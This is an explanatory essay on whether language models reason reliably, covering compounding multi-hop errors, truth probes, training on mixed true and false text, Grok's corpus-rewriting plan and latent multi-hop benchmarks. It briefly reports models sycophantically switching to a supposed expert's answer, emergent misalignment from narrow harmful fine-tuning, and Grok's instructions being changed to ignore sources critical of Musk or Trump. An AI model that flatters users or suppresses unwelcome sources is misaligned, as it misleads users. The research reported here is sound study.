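In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the one-hop questions correctly. At that rate per hop, it would answer about 99.4% of two-hop questions and 98.8% of four-hop questions correctly. With written reasoning, it answered 96.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy was far lower when it had to answer immediately.

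For longer chains, independence matters more, but there is a formula that doesn't assume it. As *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) sets out, the probability that every step succeeds is

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that step $k$ succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. This holds however the errors are related. It gives the probability of a correct chain, though, and a model can reach a correct answer without one.

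*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 967 multiple-choice questions that each require four linked steps. It also tests each step separately, supplying the correct answers to earlier steps. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got about 86%, 87%, 85% and 66% of the four steps right, and 49% of the full questions. If success at each step were independent, the expected score on the full questions would be the product of the step accuracies, 42%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the product is 48% and the actual score was 55%.

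The answer options probably explain part of the difference. One question asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. Answering it takes four steps, two of which identify the author as Bernard Shaw and his country as Ireland. But all four options are Irish parties, so a model can skip those two steps. A random guess also has a one in four chance of being right.

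But in the same test, the models also sometimes failed to combine facts. On questions where they answered all four steps correctly in isolation, their average accuracy on the full question was only about 60% without written reasoning. The product is fairly close to the real score partly because it leaves out both these failures and the help from the options, which offset each other.

### Do errors have to compound?

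A well-known argument extends this multiplication to every token a model writes. LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in a slide deck for a talk at Harvard. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains no errors is about 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

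Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes errors are independent and unrecoverable. Whether real systems fit those assumptions is an empirical question. If a model writes a wrong number and then corrects it, the answer can still end correctly. The formula's $e$ is therefore the rate of errors the model never corrects, which may be much lower than the rate of all the errors it makes.

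Tokens also differ in how much depends on them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes one error rate for the few "key" tokens on which the rest of the text depends and another for all other tokens. If 20 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the other 980 have an error rate of 0.001%, the chance of a correct answer is about 81%. These rates are illustrative, but they show how strongly the prediction depends on treating all tokens alike.

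Errors do accumulate in some tasks. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) studies long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, and attributes mistakes to small inaccuracies inside the network that build up until they cross a threshold. A formula with two parameters, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, predicted accuracy well for most of the tasks tested. The paper offers this explanation as an alternative to the view that reasoning collapses on long tasks.

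Checking steps slows the decline in accuracy. Suppose that each step is wrong with probability $e$, and that a checker catches a share $c$ of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one. If the model makes a fresh attempt whenever the checker rejects a step, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}.$$

With $e = 1\%$ and $c = 90\%$, this is about 0.1%. A chain of 100 steps is then entirely correct about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without the checker. At 1,000 steps, this falls to about 36%. Errors still compound, but the checker allows chains about ten times as long at the same reliability.

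Checking helps only if the checker catches the mistakes the model makes. If a model has wrongly learned that heptane boils at 102 °C, it may repeat that figure when asked to check it. A formal proof checker can catch invalid steps very reliably, but it cannot check whether the premises are true.

Redundant evidence also protects against error, because a conclusion that doesn't need every premise can still follow when some are false. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every report, so if each has a 1% chance of being false, the sum rule allows its probability to be as low as zero. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are. On average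 about 6.3 of them will be false, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.3/30, or 21%, however the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, it is less than one in a billion.

Most of the confidence here therefore comes from assuming independence, which is a claim about the world that logic cannot establish. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but its conclusion is well supported only under that assumption. The assumption is often doubtful for web text, where a thousand pages may copy the same mistake.

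### Five requirements

A model that goes reliably from true premises to true conclusions has to meet four requirements on each chain of reasoning, and a fifth if the chains are long:

1. The premises are true, or at least probable enough for the number of them that the conclusion needs.
2. The model recalls each premise when it is relevant. A model may give heptane's boiling point when asked for it by name, yet fail to retrieve it when the question mentions only an alkane with seven carbon atoms.
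3. The model combines the premises. This is a separate requirement from recall: Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small networks that learned both facts and still could not answer some of the two-hop questions that linked them.
4. Each step is valid, so that the model does not treat "beats at tennis" like "outscores".
5. The model, or something that checks its work, detects errors before later steps build on them.

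## What do models learn from text that mixes truths and falsehoods?

The premises a model recalls come from text that contains many false statements. Suppose half the web pages that give heptane's boiling point list the correct 98 °C, and the other half list 102 °C. A model trained on these pages is unlikely to answer 100 °C, because training rewards it for predicting figures that the pages contain, and none of them lists 100 °C. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what a model learns instead.

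The simplest account is that the model averages over the text, matching its probabilities to frequencies. It would then answer 98 °C half the time and 102 °C the other half. On the persona account, the model learns that different kinds of writers make different statements, works out from the context which kind is writing, and continues in the same way. It might give 98 °C after a passage that reads like a chemistry textbook and 102 °C after a careless one. The remaining account is that the model also represents whether a statement is true, separately from how likely anyone is to write it. It could then write "102 °C" even though its internal vectors mark that figure as false.

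### When the truth wins out

For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested the averaging account by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability,

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)},$$

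where the sum covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

Whether a model appears to favour truth over error can depend on whether the correct answer is compared with one wrong answer or with all of them combined. If a model gives 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones, the correct answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, but only as likely as all the wrong answers together. Studies of contradictory training data have usually compared the correct answer with just one wrong answer. By that measure, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a higher probability in 87% of pairs.

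By the stricter measure, the preference was much smaller. When the errors varied randomly from problem to problem, this model gave the correct solutions a share of 59%, while three smaller models showed no preference for them. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions only 49%, so it showed no clear preference between the true and false rules. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with shares of about 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent rule.

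Even when errors outnumbered correct solutions, a model could favor the correct ones more than their frequency would predict, provided that the errors were random. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct one 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. When the errors instead followed a consistent false rule, models preferred the false solutions once they were in the majority. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs did not prefer the originals.

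The truth therefore has an advantage over errors that disagree with one another. This would help a model learn 98 °C if each wrong page had a different typo, but not if every wrong page said 102 °C. Popular misconceptions resemble the second case because people copy them from one another, which may be why models repeated them when answering the questions in *TruthfulQA*.

The cause of this edge is unclear. Krestnikov originally argued that models prefer the truth because it compresses better, but withdrew the evidence for this when further controls did not support it. Models did prefer the truth, by about 56% to 44%, over one consistent false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. The models had also learned little else that they could check the false rules against. A large model that has learned the boiling points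 of neighbouring alkanes could infer that 102 °C is too high for heptane, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

### Recognising an unreliable writer

Overall frequencies can't fully explain a model's answers, because the answers also depend on the preceding text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 8B to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The model assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the persona account that Joshi and colleagues developed in 2024. On that account, a model still averages, but only over texts that resemble the one it is completing.

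Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this because a page that contains one false statement is more likely to contain another. In 2,913 news articles, they found that two events mentioned in the same article were both labelled "false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false".

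Their stronger evidence comes from an artificial world in which falsehoods always cluster. Each training example named two subjects and gave an attribute for each, much like two countries with their capitals. In a share $\rho$ of the examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that notices that the first attribute is wrong should stop expecting the second to be right. If there are many possible attributes, noticing this improves its prediction of the second attribute by an average of

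$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. That is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even this small reward was enough for a one-layer model to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones. With 99% true examples, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but it still predicted a correct attribute after a false one. Its internal vectors began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, it began to predict the correct attribute with less confidence after a false one. True and false examples did not differ in style, so the model had to detect falsehoods by comparing them with what it had memorised. In this simple setting, learning to detect an unreliable writer gave the model an internal distinction between true and false, so the persona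 account and the internal-distinction account can both be right.

Large models acquire such abilities unevenly. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints, or copies saved at intervals during training. In one test, the prompt contained correctly labeled claims that were obviously true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that goes by what sounds true will do badly on these. Accuracy jumped up and down between checkpoints.

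In a similar test, a tempting pattern in the examples pointed to the wrong answer to a sum. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and rose back to 82% within 40 billion tokens of training, out of several trillion in the full run. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so general measurement noise doesn't explain the swings.

Wen and colleagues found the same instability in personas. They gave the model about 100 unremarkable facts about Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog, as question-and-answer pairs. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the model gave its name as Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that depended on that identity, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. They suspect that shallow and general ways of answering compete for limited space in the network, and that which one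 prevails depends on recent training data. If so, whether a model favours true answers over ones that only sound true depends partly on when its developer stops training.

### How a linear probe works

Most of the evidence for an internal distinction between true and false comes from linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged. They run many true and false statements through the model and record the vector $z$ at one layer, often at the last token of each statement. An algorithm then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for which the score

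$$w \cdot z + b$$

is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The vector $w$ is called a truth direction.

Researchers then test the probe on statements it was not trained on. They usually report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that large models represent truth roughly linearly, as a direction in their activations, and that probes trained on one set of statements could work on others. Later studies disagreed about how general this direction is, partly because some probes failed on negated statements or new topics.

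Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth: definitions ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

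However, these probes failed on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then repeated them with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. Sometimes the model switched to the expert's answer. Probes trained on the five types of truth could barely distinguish these switches from honest answers, with an AUC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the types of data together, including sycophancy, did well on all of them, which shows that the information was present in the model but the probes trained only on plain statements had missed it.

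Fine-tuning may be partly responsible. Probes trained on the four types other than ethics detected sycophancy with an AUC of 0.74 in the pre-trained Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the fine-tuned version.

Superficial changes to the wording also weaken the signal. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, began with simple statements on which probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. They then added typos, negated the statements, reordered them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. Performance fell even though they trained new probes on the altered statements, so the drop can't be due only to old probes failing on new input. It was larger when the model assigned the altered text a lower probability. Performance fell in all four model families they tested, even on questions that the model answered correctly in a standard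 test. Some of the drop may occur because heavy typos and machine translation can change what a sentence claims. But the result is a concern for inference, which often requires a model to recognise a fact in unfamiliar wording.

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including statements about unfamiliar, invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They then moved the invented statements into the "true" group, retrained the probe without changing the language models, and counted how many of the probe's truth judgments changed. Up to 40% changed in the worst case, which involved word definitions. Doing the same with well-known fiction changed at most 8.2%.

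This suggests that models do not clearly separate claims about unknown things into true and false. It does not show that text about Norminsk changes whether a model treats claims about heptane as true.

### From probe to belief

A successful probe shows that a model's vectors contain information that correlates with truth, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also have detected something other than truth, such as how familiar a statement is or how often people make it.

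Researchers can test whether a model relies on a truth direction by pushing its vectors along that direction and checking whether its answers change. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B and made correct answers more probable, even after misleading sentences. Ying and colleagues got more mixed results with another 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most specialised directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers to factual questions, but the general direction slightly weakened it. The model may therefore not rely on the direction that best detects falsehood.

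Another way is to have a model assert something false and see how far it commits to the claim. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and chose false claims that each figure would have accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves. With only a prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B answered every identity question in character, but its internal representation of truth hardly changed.

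They then compared three kinds of fine-tuning. The lightest used 300 example answers written in character. The second, Open Character Training, trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, and then to describe itself as that character. The third used data that is harmful in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice. Training on such data can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

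For each, Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far false claims moved on a probe scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They also put a false claim in the model's mouth, challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree"), and separately asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Fine-tuning | Shift toward "true" on the probe | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
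|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful data | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it involves different claims. For instance, its probe figure comes from false statements about history, such as denials of atrocities.

The first row fits the idea that a model can play a character while still representing the character's mistakes as false. When challenged, the model often withdrew the claim but stayed in character. The other rows show that training can also make a model treat falsehoods more like facts and draw conclusions from them.

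Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. But its scores partly predicted the model's behaviour. After the lightest fine-tuning, the model stood by about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above average, compared with 7% of those that scored one below. When a probe and a behavioural test agree, they are better evidence of something like belief than either alone, but this relationship is too weak to explain most of the behaviour.

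### Training only on corrected text

If consistent falsehoods survive training, one remedy is to correct the text first. In June 2025, Elon Musk proposed this for Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. As Axios reported, he wrote that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain on the result. According to Telecom Live's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, Musk later said that Grok would work out what on a page was true, partly true, false or missing, and then rewrite the page.

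In Krestnikov's experiments, models increasingly preferred a consistent false rule as its share of the text grew. This suggests that correcting enough copies of a misconception to put the truth in the majority should help, even if some false copies remain. Correction would not stop invalid reasoning, or guessing at facts that a model has seen once or never, which Kalai and colleagues showed can happen even with error-free training text.

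A corrector also makes mistakes of its own. Suppose that 5% of statements are false, and that the corrector fixes 90% of these but wrongly changes 1% of the true ones. The share of false statements falls to

$$0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 1.45\%.$$

This is a large improvement, but the corrector introduced about two thirds of the remaining falsehoods. If only 1% of the statements had been false at the start, the same corrector would have raised the share to 1.09%. The new errors could also do more harm than the old ones, because a single model that has learned a misconception may write it into every page on the subject, and Krestnikov's models mostly failed to filter out consistent errors.

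Removing every falsehood might have another drawback. In the artificial world of Ravfogel and colleagues, fully trained models learned to separate true from false when 99.9% of examples were true, but not when all of them were. Training without falsehoods doesn't reward a model for recognising them, yet users will sometimes put falsehoods in their prompts. This result comes from tiny models, and no real corpus will be perfectly clean. A more practical problem is that false texts are evidence of what people believed. A model needs old physics books, or accurate accounts of them, to learn that physicists once believed in the aether.

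Grokipedia, Musk's online encyclopedia, launched in October 2025, puts the rewriting part of the proposal into practice. According to PolitiFact, Musk said his team had told Grok to correct and expand the top million Wikipedia articles. PolitiFact found that many entries copied Wikipedia almost entirely, and that where they differed, Grokipedia was more error-prone and worse sourced. A year after the launch, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many errors, but credited it with finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

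Such errors can spread to other models. The Indian Express's *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia and repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans.

Grokipedia doesn't test whether retraining on rewritten text makes a model more accurate. When Musk announced Grok 4.5 in June 2026, he singled out training data from Cursor, a coding assistant (NDTV Profit, *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus*, 2026), but did not mention a corrected corpus.

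Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. We can check heptane's boiling point with a thermometer, but many claims about history, politics and living people have no such test. Musk asked users of his social network, X, to suggest "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, for use in training Grok. PolitiFact found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Axios also found Holocaust denial among them. Neither outlet reported that xAI trained Grok on these replies, but the replies show that asking users for facts can be an unreliable way to collect true statements.

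The company that runs the corrector may also have its own interests. In February 2025, as The Decoder reported, an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions so that it would ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorised. Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, argues that Grok is a tool meant to shape what X's users accept as real. One of his examples is Grok's answer that Musk is a better role model than Jesus Christ. Musk said users had tricked Grok into such answers, and we can't tell from the answers alone whether anyone intended them.

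Readers can look up a Grokipedia entry, compare it with Wikipedia and flag a mistake, but they could do the same with a corrected training corpus only if the company published it.

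## Can models combine two facts they know without writing out the steps?

A model that had learned only true facts would still have to combine them to answer a two-hop question. The strictest test is to make the model answer without a chain of thought. For years models often failed this test even when they knew both facts, but they have improved quickly. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026), Rohan Subramani found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could often link four or five facts without written reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed two or three.

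A model can also reach a correct answer by guessing or using a shortcut, so much of the research since 2022 has focused on ruling these out.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named the problem in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on 8,693 two-hop questions about celebrities, in 17 categories. One category asks for the telephone calling code of the country where a celebrity was born. Another asks who won the Masters golf tournament in the year of a celebrity's birth. They also asked each one-hop question separately, and defined the compositionality gap as

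$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both one-hop answers right but the two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{questions with both one-hop answers right}}.$$

The gap is measured only on questions where the model gets both facts right when asked for each directly. A model that always combined the facts it knew would have a gap of zero, however few facts it knew. GPT-3's gap was roughly 40% and did not shrink in larger models, because their two-hop accuracy rose more slowly than their one-hop accuracy.

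Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on newer models, averaging over four tasks. Two required combining facts about the world, to give the birth year of a book's author or the capital of the country where a park is. The other two were translating a word's opposite into Spanish and doubling the sum of a number and 100. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but nearly all of that drop had occurred by the 70-billion-parameter model. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which can write out reasoning before it answers. The tasks differ from those of Press and colleagues, so these figures don't show whether the gap has shrunk since GPT-3.

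Small models still often fail to combine facts they can recall separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 pairs of linked facts. Each model recalled nearly every fact but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions correctly. When the models were wrong, they usually gave the bridge entity instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

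Even some of the correct answers are doubtful evidence that a model combined two facts. One of the 20 pairs links the Eiffel Tower to France, and France to its capital, Paris. A model can answer "Paris" because the tower is in that city, without using either fact.

### Looking for the bridge entity inside the network

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge entity in the network's vectors. They built TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", and ran them through three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. In this example, the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother, Lula.

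To test the first hop, they took each layer's vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into token probabilities, as the network normally does only after its last layer. Then they replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller". If the model had worked out who sang "Superstition", the original prompt should make Stevie Wonder's name more probable than the altered prompt does. At the best layer, this happened for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

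To test the second hop, they shifted the vector in the direction that makes Stevie Wonder's name more probable. They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again against 50% by chance. Larger models got better at identifying the singer but not at using the result. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues suggest that this could be why the compositionality gap did not shrink with model size.

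These percentages measure how often a quantity moved in the predicted direction, however slightly, not how often the model answered correctly. They suggest that the network sometimes takes the two-step route, but not that this route determines its answer. The evidence also varied widely with the kind of question. The largest model showed strong signs of both steps for only 12 of the 52 kinds.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for similar traces in a small Llama 3 model, using only questions that it answered correctly. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared clearly in the middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. The method can miss information that the network stores in another form, but Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that models sometimes go straight from the question to the answer.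 A model that does this has learned to associate the film with a year, which may be correct, without deriving the year from the two facts.

### Removing questions open to shortcuts

Another approach is to remove questions that a model could answer without combining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Games. But Johansson is American, so a model that has often seen her name near "United States" could answer correctly without recalling her birth year. It could also name the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

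The SOCRATES dataset contains 7,232 two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It was filtered from about 100,000 questions by removing every one whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora.

For each model, they also excluded questions as guessable if the model could still answer correctly after they replaced the subject's name with "the person". They excluded answers in which the model wrote the bridge entity first, since that is a short chain of thought.

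The same kind of search cast doubt on the older test. For 85% of the celebrity questions from Press and colleagues, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document in Dolma, a public training corpus. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. GPT-3 may not have used a shortcut each time, but the test could not rule it out.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models and measured how often each one got the two-hop answer right when it knew both facts. This is one minus the compositionality gap, with the suspect cases removed. The two best models scored very low overall, but their results depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity:

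| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is, while a typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. About 96% of the questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge, and only 166 have a country. The overall score therefore almost entirely reflects performance on year questions, and the same models would have scored far higher on a dataset with more country questions.

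The models could recall the facts in both cases. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it got 92.8% of the questions right. Yang, Kassner and colleagues speculate that models do better with countries because facts about a country appear together more often in training text. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also links success to the content of a model's training data. In its experiments, models recalled up to 97% of single facts about a held-out group of people but largely failed to combine them.

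Scores were about three times as high on a comparison set with the same kinds of questions but none of these safeguards. This suggests that shortcuts can greatly inflate results, though the filter may make the test too hard as well as fairer. A person whose name never appears in the same document as the answer is likely to be obscure, and models may be worse at using facts about obscure people, even facts they can recite.

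The clearest evidence that models can combine facts comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published all its training text in order. Yang, Kassner and colleagues examined 110 questions for which the model learned both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, although the subject and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. In 12 of the 13 cases, it began to answer the combined question only after it had learned both facts. One of these questions was about the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. So even a small model can combine facts that appeared separately in its training text, but this one did so for only about one question in eight.

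A stricter way to exclude shortcuts is to teach a model made-up facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used this method, but a model may use facts it learned in fine-tuning differently from those it learned in pre-training.

### Linking facts through numbers

A January 2026 test, the source of the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5, makes shortcuts unlikely by linking unrelated real facts through a number. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Hardly anyone would have had a reason to write about Tesla and radon together.

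Each question starts with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The next step uses that number to pick out something else:

- the element with that atomic number;
- the US state that was that number to join the union;
- the winner of an Oscar, a Nobel Prize or the Miss America contest in the year 1900 plus that number.

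Three-hop questions add another fact about the result, such as the state's motto or the prizewinner's date of birth. One asks for the day of the month on which the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of lanthanum) was born. Lanthanum is element 57, Albert Camus won in 1957, and he was born on 7 November. Gemini 3 Pro answered this correctly without writing out any steps.

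The designer limited lucky guesses by choosing question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The designer also left out descriptions that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president". That phrase appears so often next to "Andrew Johnson" that a model may treat the two as the same thing, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

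The best scores for three of the models were:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. GPT-4's three-hop score is also low enough to come from guessing.

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these questions, so its two-hop score was far below its independence baseline of about 99%.

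The scores also suggest that models can reach a limit on how many steps they can do without writing them out. A three-hop question requires the model to carry a result forward twice. If Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 60% of the time each time it did this, it would get about 36% of three-hop questions right, close to its actual 34%. At the same rate, it would get about 22% of four-hop questions right, but it scored near chance. This drop is steeper than independent failures would produce, though the comparison is rough because different questions use different facts.

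Adding meaningless text after the question raised scores substantially. When the prompt continued by counting from 1 to 300, Gemini's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. The extra tokens contain no information about the answer, and the model still writes no steps, but the tokens give the network more positions at which to compute before answering.

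Scores also depended on which facts the questions used. On a set of two-hop questions built from better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell slightly, from 60% to 53%.

Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the tester supplied the opening of the model's answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. The model might still have reasoned without the service returning the text. The tester estimated a slightly under 10% chance that this had greatly inflated Gemini's scores. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions supports that estimate, because a model writing out hidden steps should have answered many of them.

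### A prediction from 2023

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. He turned this into questions on Manifold, a prediction market. One was whether, by 2026, a model could immediately give the sum of uranium's atomic number (92) and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (76). In the January 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the correct answer, 168, in all 128 attempts.

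Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the element is lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly about 80% of the time with the counting text and 20% without it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

The same pattern appeared across many similar questions. Opus 4.5 got about 86% of the sums right, but only 7% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. For Gemini, the figures were 89% and 36%. A model can look up both numbers in a sum at once because the question names both subjects, but to name the element it must then use the sum, which isn't in the question, to look up another fact. Two-hop questions require that second lookup, so success on the sums is weaker evidence of composition.

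The tester concluded that Gao's prediction had failed and that both questions should resolve to "yes". Subramani was less sure and did not recall compelling evidence that any model before Astra could do this. In September 2026, one of Gao's markets was still open, with "yes" at 68%, although it should have closed at the end of 2025. The answer depends partly on whether Gemini really answered without reasoning, and on how much help from the prompt the question allows.

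### GPT-6 Astra

Subramani wrote 24 new prompts for the comparison between Astra and Sol, so neither model could have memorised the questions with their answers. He told the models to answer with their first token and ran each prompt at least 20 times. OpenAI's system recorded no reasoning tokens for either model.

One set of prompts shows how accuracy changes as a chain gets longer. The shortest asks which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that the model has to work out, such as the capital farthest downstream on the Danube. Each row of this table adds one more step:

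| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace, which is Ulm | 20% | 0% |

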